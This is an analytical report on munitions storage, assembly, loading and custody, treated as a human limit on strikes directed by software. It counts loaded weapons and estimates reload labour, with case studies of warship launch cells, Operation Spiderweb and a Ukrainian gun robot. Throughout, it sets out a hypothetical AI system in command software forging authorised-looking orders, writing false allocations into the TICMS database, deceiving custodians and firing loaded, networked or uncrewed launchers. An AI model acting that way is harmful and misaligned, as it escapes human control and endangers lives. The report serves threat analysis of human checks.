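# Munitions handling, loading and custody as a limit on strikes directed by software

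## What has to happen before software can fire a weapon?

Munitions handling is the work of storing a weapon, assembling it, moving it to an aircraft or launcher, attaching it and making it ready to fire. A munition is a bomb, missile, shell, torpedo or explosive drone, including its warhead and its fuze, the device that sets off the explosive. Handlers, the people who do this work, are mostly technicians on airfields, in ships' magazines or in artillery units, and they have no part in choosing targets or deciding to fire.

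Armed forces already use software to plan attacks, pass orders and track stocks. In a software-directed strike, the target, the timing or the release order comes from a computer system, whether or not a human approves it. An AI system inside that command software might issue strike orders that no leader wanted, or alter genuine ones. But it cannot carry a bomb out of a bunker or hang one under a wing, so it would need people, or machines that had replaced them, to move and load any weapon not yet on its launcher. How much this limits the system depends on what the work involves.

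### One guided bomb, from storage to release

The GBU-38, a common American guided bomb, consists of a 500-pound Mark 82 bomb body, a fuze and a tail kit that steers it by satellite navigation. Crews normally assemble it shortly before use. In Law's *How to build a bomb*, the supervisor of a U.S. Air Force team assembling GBU-38s starts by correcting some people's belief that "you open a box and there is a bomb."

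The sequence begins with a request, usually an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft to missions and targets, or a flying schedule. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Munitions Management* (2024), the service's manual for conventional stocks, an office generally called Munitions Control ranks requests as they arrive. Staff then look for bombs that are already built and pick components for the rest. They also check that the unit has an approved allocation of the munition, except in wartime, when only stock and safety limit what a unit can have.

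Storage crews then take the parts out of a locked magazine, which requires a work order or job number. They log the move in the Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System (TICMS), a cloud-hosted database that holds the location and condition of the service's munitions. The target is to enter each transaction within an hour.

The next step is build-up, in which a team assembles a usable weapon from stored parts. In Law's account, the team loads the bomb body onto a trolley that runs on rails. One group fits the front end while another installs the fuzes, and the bomb then slides along to a group that adds the fins and guidance system. The supervisor inspects the finished weapons before they go onto a trailer. On the day Law describes, the pad held 10,000 pounds of explosive.

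TICMS gives each finished bomb, or each batch of identical ones, its own number. The manual recommends entering the assembly in the database before physical work starts, so the record can exist before the bomb does. If the database is down, crews write the details on a paper form and build the bomb anyway.

A delivery crew takes the trailer along set routes for explosives to a holding area or straight to the parked aircraft, and reports the delivery to Munitions Control.

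The next step is loading, which means attaching the munition to the aircraft, launcher, gun or drone that will deliver it. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Armament Systems Management* (2025) sets the loading crew at three people for fighters such as the F-16 and F-35, and four for the B-1, B-2 and B-52 bombers. In a crew of three, the chief runs the operation, another member prepares the aircraft, and the third prepares the bomb and drives the lift truck. An airman in Task & Purpose's *How airmen perform the fine art of arming F-16 fighter jets* explains that the truck, which works a bit like a forklift, has to make fine adjustments because the bomb must line up precisely with its mounting. The MQ-9 drone has no pilot aboard, but it also takes a loading crew of three, the same number as an F-16.

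Weapons loaders are hard to replace at short notice. The Air Force certifies them by crew position and type of munition, and a full-time loader who goes more than 90 days without loading a given type normally loses certification for it. However, uncertified people may load live conventional weapons if at least two certifying officials supervise them directly and the maintenance commander approves.

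Arming, the last job on the ground, means removing the final physical safeguards so that a loaded weapon can function when released. The Air Force groups these steps under the heading "immediately prior to launch" and allows qualified staff from any aircraft maintenance or munitions trade to help with them, supervised by someone qualified to run the checklist. Crews usually arm weapons near the end of the runway, though a base can authorise it in the parking area.

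After that, no handler touches the bomb. The aircrew releases it, or a remote crew does if the aircraft is a drone. A GBU-38 takes its target coordinates from the aircraft, and the aircrew can change them in flight, so the people who assembled and loaded the bomb may have gone off shift before anyone decides where it will land.

Software carries the tasking that starts the work, shows staff which parts are in which magazine, records the work orders, and finally passes coordinates to the weapon. People still do the physical work between the magazine and the runway, using trolleys, trailers and lift trucks. A false entry in TICMS therefore moves nothing by itself, though a false work order might cause munitions to be moved if somebody acts on it.

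### A missile that arrives sealed

Much of this labour is needed because the bomb comes as a kit. The Air Force also stocks munitions that reach the base complete, which it calls all-up rounds. These can go to the holding area without assembly, but air crews still have to hang them on an aircraft and arm them.

Many missiles fired from the ground or from ships need even fewer steps before firing, because the shipping container is also the launch tube. For the U.S. Army Tactical Missile System, for example, factory workers install the motor, guidance, warhead and fuze and seal the missile into a pod, so nobody in the field has to assemble anything or fit a fuze. The Army stores the pod unopened, a truck brings it forward, and the launcher's crew hoists it aboard with the launcher's own winch. The crew can then fire from inside the cab, using target data that arrives over a digital link.

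On a warship, a missile can be loaded months before it is fired. A crane in port lowers the missile, sealed in a canister, into a vertical cell in the deck, and sailors connect the canister to the ship's electronics. The order to fire later travels from a console to the cell as an electrical signal, when the people who loaded the missile may be asleep or ashore.

Such a missile was assembled in a factory and loaded months earlier, and its circuits handle arming. It needs only the order to fire and whatever keys, switches and approvals the crew's procedures require. It is a loaded weapon in the full sense, meaning a munition already on its launcher that needs no further handling before someone, or something, can fire it. A bomb under the wing of a parked fighter does not quite meet that definition if ground crew still have to remove its safeguards. Some nuclear warheads are also already loaded.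 The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons*, a public handbook, describes its most ready warheads as either loaded on missiles or available to be put on aircraft within a required time.

### Holding a weapon, ordering its use, and making it work

Custody is formal responsibility for a weapon and physical control of access to it. The term is defined most exactly in nuclear policy. A U.S. Department of Defense transport manual defines it as "responsibility for the control of, transfer and movement of, and access to" nuclear weapons, and also includes the duty to account for them. Conventional munitions also have custodians. At an American air base, one named official is responsible for the whole stock, and munitions staff must check a recipient's credentials and get a signature before handing anything over.

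Custody of a weapon and the authority to order its use belong to different people, such as the sergeant who holds the key to a magazine and the general who can order a strike. The weapon must also be in working order when someone tries to fire it.

Authority to use a nuclear weapon, custody of it and the ability to arm it can all be separate. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), an American unit keeps custody of the bombs that allied NATO aircraft would carry. NATO commanders convey the authority for the mission, and the custodians hand a weapon to the allied unit only when they receive a valid nuclear control order. A warhead may also contain a permissive action link, a coded lock that disables the circuits needed for arming until someone enters the right code. Even with an authorised mission, an allied pilot could in principle lack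 the bomb or the code to arm it.

Conventional munitions generally have no such lock. Once one is on its launcher and armed, whoever controls the firing circuit can fire it, with or without authority. An AI system that took over command software could produce orders that looked authorised. Where launchers take their firing commands from the same network, it might also gain the technical ability to fire what was already loaded. It would not gain custody of a bomb in a locked bunker, and would have to persuade or deceive the custodians into releasing it.

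### Two ways handling could obstruct a strike

The labour limit is the maximum number of strikes possible given how fast people can handle and load munitions. The refusal check is the chance that handlers notice something wrong and refuse to do the work. The two depend on different facts, although they are easily conflated as "humans in the loop".

The labour needed to build bombs limits how many software can obtain, however fast it sends orders. In the U.S. Air Force's *Ammo airmen build munitions for war*, a sergeant estimates that eight people need about two hours to build 12 satellite-guided bombs of the 2,000-pound class. At that rate, the same team would need 20 hours to build the bombs for a false order of 120, before anyone loaded one. Another U.S. Air Force account gives a faster rate of 12 in under an hour for a bomb of the same family, which would cut the job to about ten hours.

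Munitions handling limits the rate of strikes but does not prevent them. The first dozen bombs are ready in an hour or two, and those may be enough to start a war. Stocks of ready-built bombs also allow a higher rate for a while, since staff use those first.

Whether handlers refuse a request depends on what they can see, and in the routine described above they see rather little. They compare lot numbers, part numbers and condition codes, look for munitions under restriction, and verify that the person collecting is authorized to do so. A fuze from a suspended lot ought to stop the work, but a legitimate-looking request for a strike on the wrong city would pass, because none of these checks concerns the target.

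Crews often load weapons before anyone has chosen a target. A U.S. Air Force account describes how munitions crews supporting B-1 bombers prepare a "standard configuration load", a pre-selected assortment that lets ground commanders call on the aircraft quickly. The crew loading it has no target to object to. Working habits also make objections less likely, since the U.S. Air Force munitions manual tells staff to meet demands as quickly and efficiently as they can and warns against controls that slow them down.

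Handlers should find it easier to notice a sudden, bogus order for live war stock in peacetime than in the middle of a campaign. The order would have to pass the allocation check, and war reserve munitions must stay where they are unless headquarters or a combatant commander approves a move. But staff check allocations against a report from TICMS, so an intruder who could write to that database could perhaps add the missing allocation along with the order.

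The labour limit can therefore hold even when the refusal check fails completely. A crew that believes a forged order will not refuse it, but still needs the usual two hours for 12 bombs.

Munitions handlers can still be a check on strikes even where the need for their labour is not much of a limit. Handing over a single nuclear bomb takes little labour, but its custodians are supposed to keep it until a valid order arrives. Automation could create a similar situation in conventional forces. If machines did nearly all the lifting in a magazine but one operator still had to approve each movement, labour would hardly limit strikes, and the check would depend on that operator, who might review each request carefully or approve them without looking.

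The speed and judgement of handlers can limit a strike only while the weapon still needs handling. A missile already loaded in a ship's launch cell needs none, so neither affects whether it is launched.

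## How many weapons are already loaded?

Suppose a force starts with L loaded weapons, which need no more handling, and its handlers can load r more each day. If each weapon counts as one strike, the number of strikes possible by day t is at most

L + rt

until the force runs out of stock. At the start t is zero, so the handlers' speed has no bearing on the first salvo, which can be as large as L. If they stop work, r falls to zero and the total stays at L.

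L, the number of loaded weapons, is an upper limit on how many an AI system in control of command software could fire. The system might be able to fire only some of them, because a loaded missile may be out of range of its target or may need a crew member to turn a key.

### Missiles aboard ships

The best-documented stock of loaded conventional missiles is at sea, in vertical launch cells, which hold one canister each. According to *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the U.S. Navy had about 9,900 cells in 2024, including 1,168 in submarines, and China's navy had about 4,200. bne IntelliNews' *The inexorable rise of the Chinese navy* gives rougher figures for other fleets: 2,800 cells for Europe, 2,600 for Russia, 950 for Japan, 650 for South Korea, around 200 for Iran and 100 for North Korea. Adding its figures for the United States (8,400) and China (4,300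 to 5,500) gives a total of about 20,000 to 21,000 cells.

These are counts of tubes, and navies keep the contents secret. Some tubes are empty, since ships normally unload their missiles before a long stay in a shipyard. Others hold several missiles. One tube can fit four Evolved Sea Sparrows, which are small air-defence missiles, according to The War Zone, a defence news site.

Many of the missiles are also designed to shoot down aircraft and other missiles, and would be useless for attacking a city or a base. The Tomahawk is the main American missile for hitting land targets from a ship. CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, a study of American stocks after the 2026 war with Iran, estimates that Tomahawks fill 10 to 50 per cent of the cells on a typical destroyer or cruiser. The fleet as a whole cannot be at the top of that range, because filling half of the roughly 8,700 cells on American surface ships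 would take more than 4,300 Tomahawks, and CSIS's *The 850 Tomahawks Launched in Operation Epic Fury Is the Most Fired* estimates the entire stock in the low 3,000s.

### The arithmetic for one destroyer

The newer American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers have 96 cells, 32 forward and 64 aft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA 2015), a Washington think tank, assumes that a destroyer carries 24 Tomahawks, 32 SM-2 and 16 SM-6 air-defence missiles, six SM-3 ballistic-missile interceptors, and 32 Sea Sparrows packed into eight cells. That load fills 86 cells, leaving ten on a 96-cell ship for anti-submarine rockets.

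A naval officer's thesis, *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Surface-to-Air-Missiles for Guided Missile Destroyer Loadout* (Campbell, 2025), gives half of the 96 cells to SM-2s and SM-6s, the same share as in the CSBA load, and the other half to Tomahawks, anti-submarine rockets and SM-3s. Both loads are planning assumptions, and real ships can carry many more than 24 Tomahawks. *Operation Epic Fury's Tomahawk Fires* (Naval News, 2026), a count based on published photographs and video, includes a tally on the bridge of USS Thomas Hudner showing 44 Tomahawk launches in the first week of the Iran war.

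The ship normally has to go into port to refill the cells. Handlers have to seal each new canister into its cell and set up the system that carries away the missile's exhaust. A member of the Navy's cargo-handling battalion told Maritime Reporter (2025) that setting up the exhaust system can be "very laborious", while taking out the empty canisters is quick. The same handler said that loading a ship takes ten hours as standard, and a large load about two days. With enough cranes and space, teams can work on the forward and aft cells at once, but they often have to finish one end before moving the equipment to the other.

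Other published times are similar. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Tests At-Sea VLS Reloading During Command Drills* (2025) says reloading takes up to half an hour per cell, and sometimes more. At two cells an hour, 96 cells take 48 hours of continuous work. A 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article allowed two to three days for a full load. Crews may have become faster since then. Navy officials told Fabey, in *US Navy focuses on faster rearming of surface ships*, that rearming at forward piers had sped up during the fighting in the Red Sea.

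Suppose a destroyer is already at a suitable pier, with replacement missiles on the quay. Assuming one missile per cell for simplicity, L is 96 and r is 48 a day. The ship can fire 96 missiles immediately, and the total could reach 96 + (48 × 2) = 192 after two days. If the handlers refuse to work, the total stays at 96.

Most ships on operations are far from such a pier. According to the Naval Institute article, the nearest port able to reload missiles was more than a week's sail from many of the world's likely trouble spots, if there was one at all. If a ship takes seven days to reach port, two to load and seven to return, it gets 96 new missiles every 16 days, or six a day on average. The total would then not reach 192 until day 16. Before then, the formula overstates the total. It gives 138 strikes by day seven, when the ship has fired only its first 96 missiles and is just arriving in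 port with empty cells.

The numbers are smaller for attacks on land. With the CSBA load, L is 24 Tomahawks. Replacing them would take about 12 hours at the pier, or about two weeks with a seven-day passage each way. But the ship can launch all 24 before any handler learns of the strike.

In the war with Iran, American ships fired more than 850 Tomahawks in the first month. CSIS estimated that this was equal to about half the number of launchers available in the region and perhaps most of the Tomahawks there. By the ceasefire, after 39 days, the total had passed 1,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in late March that the Navy had needed to resupply at least some of the warships involved. The missiles already aboard the fleet could therefore have covered most of the Tomahawk strikes, but some of the rest required reloading.

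However, 1,000 Tomahawks could have hit at most about one in thirteen of the more than 13,000 targets that American forces struck in those 39 days. CSIS says that once Iran's air defences were down, the United States moved to cheaper, shorter-range munitions, mostly carried by aircraft. Ground crews would have had to load most of those during the war. Without those crews, the United States could still have carried out the opening attack, but little of what followed.

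### Attempts to reload at sea

Reloading at sea would remove the long voyage to port. CSIS estimated that it could add the equivalent of 2,016 cells to the American fleet, or about 20 per cent. In the example above, a destroyer that could reload on station as fast as at a pier would get 48 missiles a day instead of six.

The U.S. Navy has held a series of trials on loading destroyers from other ships. It scheduled one for October 2022 in San Diego, to test loading USS Spruance from an offshore support vessel. In 2023, crews at a pier in Norfolk used a supply ship's crane to load simulated missiles into another destroyer, USS Porter.

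In October 2024, the US Navy first tested the Transferrable Reload At-sea Method (TRAM), a hydraulic device for reloading vertical launching systems, on a moving warship in open ocean. Sailors on the cruiser USS Chosin used it to load one empty canister while steaming alongside a supply ship off San Diego. TRAM revives a design from the 1990s (McMahon, 2024, *Navy Demonstrates First At-sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System*).

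In July 2025 the Navy tried a different method near Norfolk, using the crane ship Gopher State to reload the destroyer USS Farragut. The crane loaded the forward cells with an ordinary lift. For the aft cells, handlers fixed a frame over the deck and the crane brought across a mechanism holding two canisters at a time, which could make reloading much faster. But the ships were moored, so the trial did not test the hardest part, which is lowering a canister more than 20 feet long into a narrow tube while both ships are moving.

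None of these trials put a live missile into a ship under way, and the target date seems to have slipped. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test* (2024) reported that the Navy expected warships to be able to rearm under way by 2027. A year later Maritime Reporter wrote that the Navy wanted TRAM in the fleet in two to three years, meaning late 2027 or 2028. CSIS wrote in April 2026 that ships still could not reload at sea.

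Naval News' *U.S. Congress Wants to Review At-Sea VLS Reloading Plans* reports that a House committee, in its draft of the 2027 defence bill, asks the Navy for a briefing and refers to "uncertainty regarding the availability of future at-sea rearming capabilities". The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is redesigning TRAM, and the Navy plans further tests, including some with torpedoes.

Success would raise r without changing L, and it would still require handlers. The Farragut trial relied on the same cargo-handling battalion that reloads ships in port, and the sailors on Chosin operated TRAM themselves.

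### Launchers on land and on uncrewed vessels

Air-defence launchers on land often stand loaded, because an attack may leave no time to load them. The American THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, has the clearest public numbers. According to CSIS, the United States has eight batteries, each with six launchers that hold eight interceptors apiece. If every launcher were full, 384 interceptors would be loaded. The real number is probably lower, since American forces fired more than 150 in a twelve-day war with Iran in 2025 and others in 2026, and have received no new ones since August 2023.

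A THAAD interceptor cannot attack a city. Patriot, the more common American system, can shoot down aircraft as well as missiles, so a loaded Patriot battery given a false order could destroy an airliner without any help from munitions handlers. Eighteen other countries use Patriot, but there is no public count of how many launchers are loaded on a given day.

Rocket artillery is less likely to be loaded in peacetime. An American HIMARS truck carries one pod, which holds six guided rockets or one or two larger missiles. Armies generally keep the pods in storage until a unit deploys or trains. In a war or crisis many more trucks will be loaded, so L rises when a false order is also easiest to believe.

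Some newer launchers fit inside a standard shipping container or sit on a vehicle with no crew. A battery of the U.S. Army's Typhon has four trailer-mounted launchers, each with four cells for Tomahawk or SM-6 missiles. The Army took a Typhon to the Philippines for an exercise in April 2024 and left it there afterwards. In 2021 the U.S. Navy fired an SM-6 from a container on the deck of Ranger, a test vessel that can sail without a crew. If a navy sends such a vessel out with loaded missiles and no crew, nobody is aboard to refuse an order to fire.

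The U.S. Marine Corps is buying NMESIS, a crewless truck that carries two anti-ship missiles. The U.S. Navy's budget request for 2027 includes 32 of these trucks and 103 missiles. The trucks could hold 64 of the missiles, ready to fire by remote command, and people would have to load the other 39 later. These figures cover purchases, and governments do not publish how many container or truck launchers they keep loaded.

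Explosive drones can also be kept loaded. The American Switchblade and the Israeli Harop both come in a tube or canister that is also the launcher, so a soldier or a vehicle can carry them ready to fly. The size of the stocks is again secret, but one recent attack shows how much a force can do with drones it loaded long before.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that it had hidden in trucks inside Russia. One target, Belaya air base in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. According to the Ukrainian account in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the trucks parked near the bases, the roofs of the cabins on their trailers opened by remote control, and 117 drones flew out. Pilots outside Russia steered them to the aircraft.

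The handling had taken place over the previous 18 months. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how a Ukrainian couple living in Chelyabinsk, Russia, set up front companies, rented warehouses and assembled 150 drones. They also bought the trucks and hired Russian drivers, whom the SBU secretly checked for links to Russian intelligence. Four days before the attack, the couple crossed into Kazakhstan posing as tourists.

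The drivers reportedly did not know what they were carrying. One of them noticed that a cabin roof had shifted, looked inside and found the drones. He called his employer, who told him, with help from the head of the SBU, that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The explosives were out of sight, and he believed the story and repaired the roof. Another driver reported an electrical fault and then stopped answering his phone. The cabin on his truck had caught fire and exploded, and he had died.

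This may be connected with the failure of one of the planned strikes. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, lists five target bases and reports that the strike on one of them, Ukrainka in the Russian far east, did not take place because munitions exploded on the way.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. Ukraine says it hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the bombers Russia uses to launch cruise missiles. Janes compared satellite images with video of the attack and found 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (Weaver, 2025), written five days after the attack, gives a confirmed minimum of 13 aircraft. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases, and said it had repelled the attacks in three other regions.

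The gap exists partly because the Ukrainian figure includes aircraft that were only damaged, and satellite images can miss small holes. But Janes counts only 22 even when it includes every doubtful case, so the figure of 41 remains unproven. Even the lower estimate is a serious loss, because 11 of the 12 aircraft that Janes lists as destroyed were long-range bombers of types that Russia stopped building in the early 1990s.

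In the formula, L was 117 and r was zero, because nobody was waiting to reload the cabins. The people who had prepared the drones had already left Russia, and a handler who changed their mind on the morning of 1 June could have done nothing from Kazakhstan. The drivers were closer, but they did not know they were handling weapons.

People still flew the drones. The SBU said some lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, but Weaver found no evidence for claims that the attack was fully autonomous. In the published footage, the drones move slowly, as they would if a distant pilot were flying them, and operators seem to have taken over for the final approach. Weaver expects a later attack could work without pilots, and notes that a small drone can lie switched off for days or weeks before someone launches it remotely.

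## How much human work does each further strike need?

Ukraine used each drone only once in Operation Spiderweb, so nobody had to reload. A longer campaign also depends on the daily loading rate, r, which depends on how much work each weapon takes.

### Loading a fighter or a bomber

An American fighter has a load crew of three. Parra (2005), in *Weapon loaders at Cannon AFB put to the test*, describes a competition in which F-16 crews had 62 minutes to load missiles and bombs, and reports that they usually needed 45 to 50. F-35 crews at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona had a 30-minute limit, according to *4th Quarter Weapons Load Comp* (DVIDS, 2025), a caption from the U.S. military's picture service.

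Competitions are a poor guide to wartime. The U.S. Air Force measures standard loading times under controlled conditions to certify crews, and tells units not to use them to work out how fast they can get aircraft ready. The time an aircraft spends on the ground between flights is a better guide. *Crews Refuel and Reload F-35 During Hot Turn* (Abordo, 2025) puts this at about three hours for an F-35 with its engine off, including refuelling. In a "hot" turn, ground crews refuel and load the aircraft with its engine running, and it takes off again in less than half that time.

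Bombers have load crews of four, and a B-1 can hold 24 cruise missiles internally, according to The War Zone's *B-1B To Finally Get New External Pylons Drastically Expanding Missile Carriage Potential*. The Air Force does not seem to have published a loading time for any of its bombers. If each missile took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, one crew would need six hours to load all 24.

Two crews could do the loading in three. The Air Force calls this dual loading, and it is its main way of loading bombers quickly. The crews work independently on the same aircraft, from one trailer or several. They must not load while others refuel, because the aircraft can settle on its wheels. Better equipment may also save time. In February 2026, airmen at Dyess Air Force Base in Texas first used special frames to load cruise missiles (DVIDS, *7th Munitions Squadron sharpens their edge*, 2026).

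### Building the bombs

The Air Force still teaches its munitions staff to build bombs by hand. *A Booming Legacy* (Wallace, 2026) describes the service's bomb-building school in California, where students move heavy bomb bodies onto roller lines and assemble more than 1,000 live munitions in a four-day exercise. A general ordered the school to be set up after the Vietnam War, which had shown that the armed forces were losing the ability to produce munitions in bulk in a war zone.

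An exercise at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota in June 2025 gives a rough measure of the labour. As Ransum (2025), in *Minot AFB marks historic 1st during Combat Ammunition Production Exercise*, reports, about 248 people took part, and they built over 1,200 munitions in four days of 12-hour shifts. If all of them worked every shift, that is

248 × 12 × 4 = 11,904 person-hours,

or about ten for each munition. The sergeant's estimate of eight people building 12 bombs in two hours comes to only 1.3 person-hours per bomb. Part of the gap is probably real work outside the assembly line, since the Minot total includes people who took munitions apart again. Inexperience may explain some of the rest. One of the organisers said that most of the younger airmen had never assembled munitions at speed.

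The bombs then went out to two B-52s, and the same organiser said that load crews had to load "every single one" of them. The two aircraft cannot have carried them all at once, because the munitions contained over 350,000 pounds of explosive and each B-52 can lift only about 70,000 pounds of weapons. The crews must have either loaded and unloaded the bombers repeatedly or loaded only part of the total.

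Daily output in a real campaign can be much lower than at Minot. One U.S. Air Force munitions unit set a record for the war against Islamic State by supplying 53 munitions in a day. The small number of targets probably limited that total as much as the unit's speed did.

The choice of weapon also changes how the work is divided. B-52s began the 2026 campaign against Iran with long-range missiles and by late March were carrying cheaper satellite-guided bombs, according to *Early Lessons of Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Because guided bombs come as kits, each one needed more work from bomb builders than a missile did.

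### A squadron with half its load crews

Suppose a squadron has 24 F-35s and six load crews, and each crew works 12 hours a day. Suppose also that a crew stays with one aircraft for the whole of a normal three-hour turn. Each crew can then handle four aircraft a day, and the squadron can arm

6 × (12 ÷ 3) = 24 sorties a day.

A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. If half the crews are absent, the number falls to 12.

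The loss is smaller on the first day if the aircraft are already loaded. With all 24 loaded, the squadron could fly up to 48 sorties that day with all its load crews and 36 with half of them, a drop of a quarter. By the end of the third day, the totals would be 96 and 60. If every load crew stayed away, the squadron could fly only the 24 sorties for which its aircraft were already armed.

Hot turns could make up for the missing people. If a turn takes an hour and a half, each crew can arm eight aircraft a day, so three crews can arm aircraft for 24 sorties, as many as six crews could normally. But the Air Force lets only people with extra training do hot turns, and they lose the qualification if they go more than six months without an evaluation.

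The example may also exaggerate how much the load crews matter, because they are unlikely to be busy for all three hours. At the F-16 rate of 50 minutes, a crew could load 14 aircraft in a shift, and three crews could load 42. Fuel, repairs or tired pilots might well keep a squadron of 24 aircraft below that number anyway, so it could lose half its load crews without flying fewer strikes.

A commander could also replace some of the absent people. The Air Force lets staff from other maintenance and munitions trades practise as members of a load crew, though not as its chief, which makes them easier to certify later. The service has also fought while short of ground staff before. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) describes years of damaging cuts to maintenance and support personnel, yet reports thousands of combat sorties in the war with Iran.

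By the same figures, an F-35 sortie carrying two 2,000-pound bombs internally takes 12 to 29 person-hours of loading and bomb building, or roughly 6 to 15 per bomb, not counting repairs. Three loaders working for three hours account for nine of those person-hours. Building the two bombs adds about three at the sergeant's rate, or 20 at the Minot rate. At the sergeant's rate, one team of eight could build the 48 bombs for a day's 24 sorties in a single eight-hour shift.

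So a squadron needs only a few dozen handlers to keep bombing at this rate. If an AI system issued false orders, it would need those handlers to cooperate for as long as the strikes went on. Losing half of them would slow the strikes but not end them.

### Taking out the pilot

An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard who must rest between flights, but people still have to load its weapons. The MQ-9 drone, for example, has a three-person load crew.

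The U.S. Air Force hopes to do better with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that can fly alone or alongside crewed fighters. One of the first two types is the YFQ-44A Fury, made by the American company Anduril. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base in California in which operational airmen, rather than engineers and test pilots, prepared and flew the Fury on every sortie.

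In July 2026 the same unit took the YFQ-44A to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech* (2026) shows airmen preparing to load inert AIM-120 air-to-air missiles. According to the caption, the exercise provided information needed to validate the "reduced logistical footprint" of such aircraft at remote forward bases. The caption does not give the crew size or loading time, so the saving remains an aim. The Air Force's loading manual does not yet list a crew size for the YFQ-44A.

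The Mitchell Institute, a think tank belonging to the Air & Space Forces Association, used a series of wargames to study how to keep these uncrewed aircraft flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Study* summarises the findings. The players had 16 variants of the aircraft, and Mark Gunzinger, the retired colonel who wrote the study, argued that these must not need 16 separate supply chains. Variants that share weapons and loading equipment would put less strain on ground staff. A crew trained on one variant could presumably also load another, which would make absent handlers easier to replace.

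Major General Joseph Kunkel, then head of Air Force Futures, the service's planning office, said the aircraft must be able to fly for hundreds of hours without much physical work by maintainers. That would greatly reduce repair work, but handlers would still have to reload the missiles. If an aircraft flew 200 hours in two-hour sorties and fired its missiles on each one, handlers would have to load it 100 times, even if it needed no repairs.

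Some missions do not require reloading. The study favoured using the aircraft for electronic warfare, such as jamming an enemy's air defences, which uses no ammunition. An armed aircraft that patrols and returns without firing needs no new missiles either. But aircraft that carry out repeated strikes with missiles or bombs still need reloading, even without a pilot.

Total ground work may rise. Gunzinger said uncrewed aircraft must add to the fighter force, not replace it, so they need support on top of what crewed fighters already get. Players in the wargames also liked to base uncrewed aircraft at small sites closer to the enemy. Spreading the aircraft out could require more load crews, unless crews travel between sites or each aircraft needs fewer people.

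### Crews for small attack drones

One person can carry a small attack drone. But most of those that Ukraine flies by video link are destroyed when they hit their target, so each strike needs a newly prepared drone. A typical crew has a pilot, a second person who follows the map or the picture from a reconnaissance drone, and someone who fits the battery and the explosive. Larger drones that drop bombs can return, but the crew must then fit a fresh battery and reload them.

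If a crew of three launched one drone every half hour, each strike would take 1.5 person-hours. The half hour is an assumption, but even if each launch took an hour, the labour would be well below the 6 to 15 person-hours for an F-35's bomb. The drone's explosive charge is also far smaller, so it takes many drones to damage a building as much as one large bomb can.

Other people support the crews. In August 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported on a workshop, larger than most, where 120 people supported the drone pilots of one Ukrainian assault brigade. The staff talk to pilots every day and tell Ukrainian forces and manufacturers about changes in Russian technology. Without this help, a crew could keep using the drones it already had for a while, but they might soon stop reaching their targets.

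### The Droid TW 12.7

Armed ground vehicles can stay in place much longer than a drone can fly. The best-known example is the Droid TW 12.7, a remotely operated tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun. A Ukrainian unit says it held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers there.

The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes the vehicle and sells it for $26,000 to $29,000, and its gun carries 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. The unit that used it was NC13, a company of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in armed ground vehicles and is commanded by Mykola Zinkevych (callsign Makar).

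The vehicle replaced an infantry team at a contested crossroads. Drones overhead watched for Russian soldiers, and when they confirmed a threat, the vehicle's operator received a signal and fired from about 10 km away. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps, which includes the brigade, gave this account in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*. The corps says the vehicle stopped every attempt to break through and that no Ukrainian soldier died. Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*, which summarises a Telegraph report, adds that the vehicle did the work of three to six soldiers and that the Russians never hit it.

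The robot still needed handlers. According to Zinkevych in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*, it drove back every two days to a crew sheltering about 4 km from the line of contact. The crew took about four hours to service the gun, restock the ammunition and recharge the battery. The unit later bought spare battery packs with its own money, which cut the time to two hours.

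Over 45 days that makes about 22 visits. At four hours per visit, the vehicle was away for about 88 hours, or 8 per cent of the time, not counting the drive. If it got 300 rounds at each visit, it could fire 150 a day on average. A gun of this type can fire 300 rounds in less than a minute, so its "constant" fire must have come in short bursts, unless somebody brought more ammunition between visits. The corps spokesperson said there was never enough battery charge or ammunition.

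An earlier account describes a different routine. Zinkevych said in a November 2025 interview with DevDroid that the vehicle moved up to the position each day and withdrew to a covered spot each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Khomenko likewise writes in *Ukraine's Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month* that an operator switched it on every morning and sent it forward.

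Both versions could be true if the vehicle spent its nights under cover near the crossroads and went back to the service crew every second day. In that case it did not hold the position around the clock, although the phrase "45 days straight" suggests that it did. Zinkevych also told Business Insider that the vehicle served at several positions during those weeks, moving whenever a local command post asked for it.

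The reported dates also conflict. Kyiv Post cites a report of 15 November that placed the mission in late October and early November, but a 45-day mission that ended by 15 November must have begun by 1 October. Business Insider places it in December, and the corps spokesperson said it was in the summer. The discrepancies may come from careless retelling or from treating several deployments as one.

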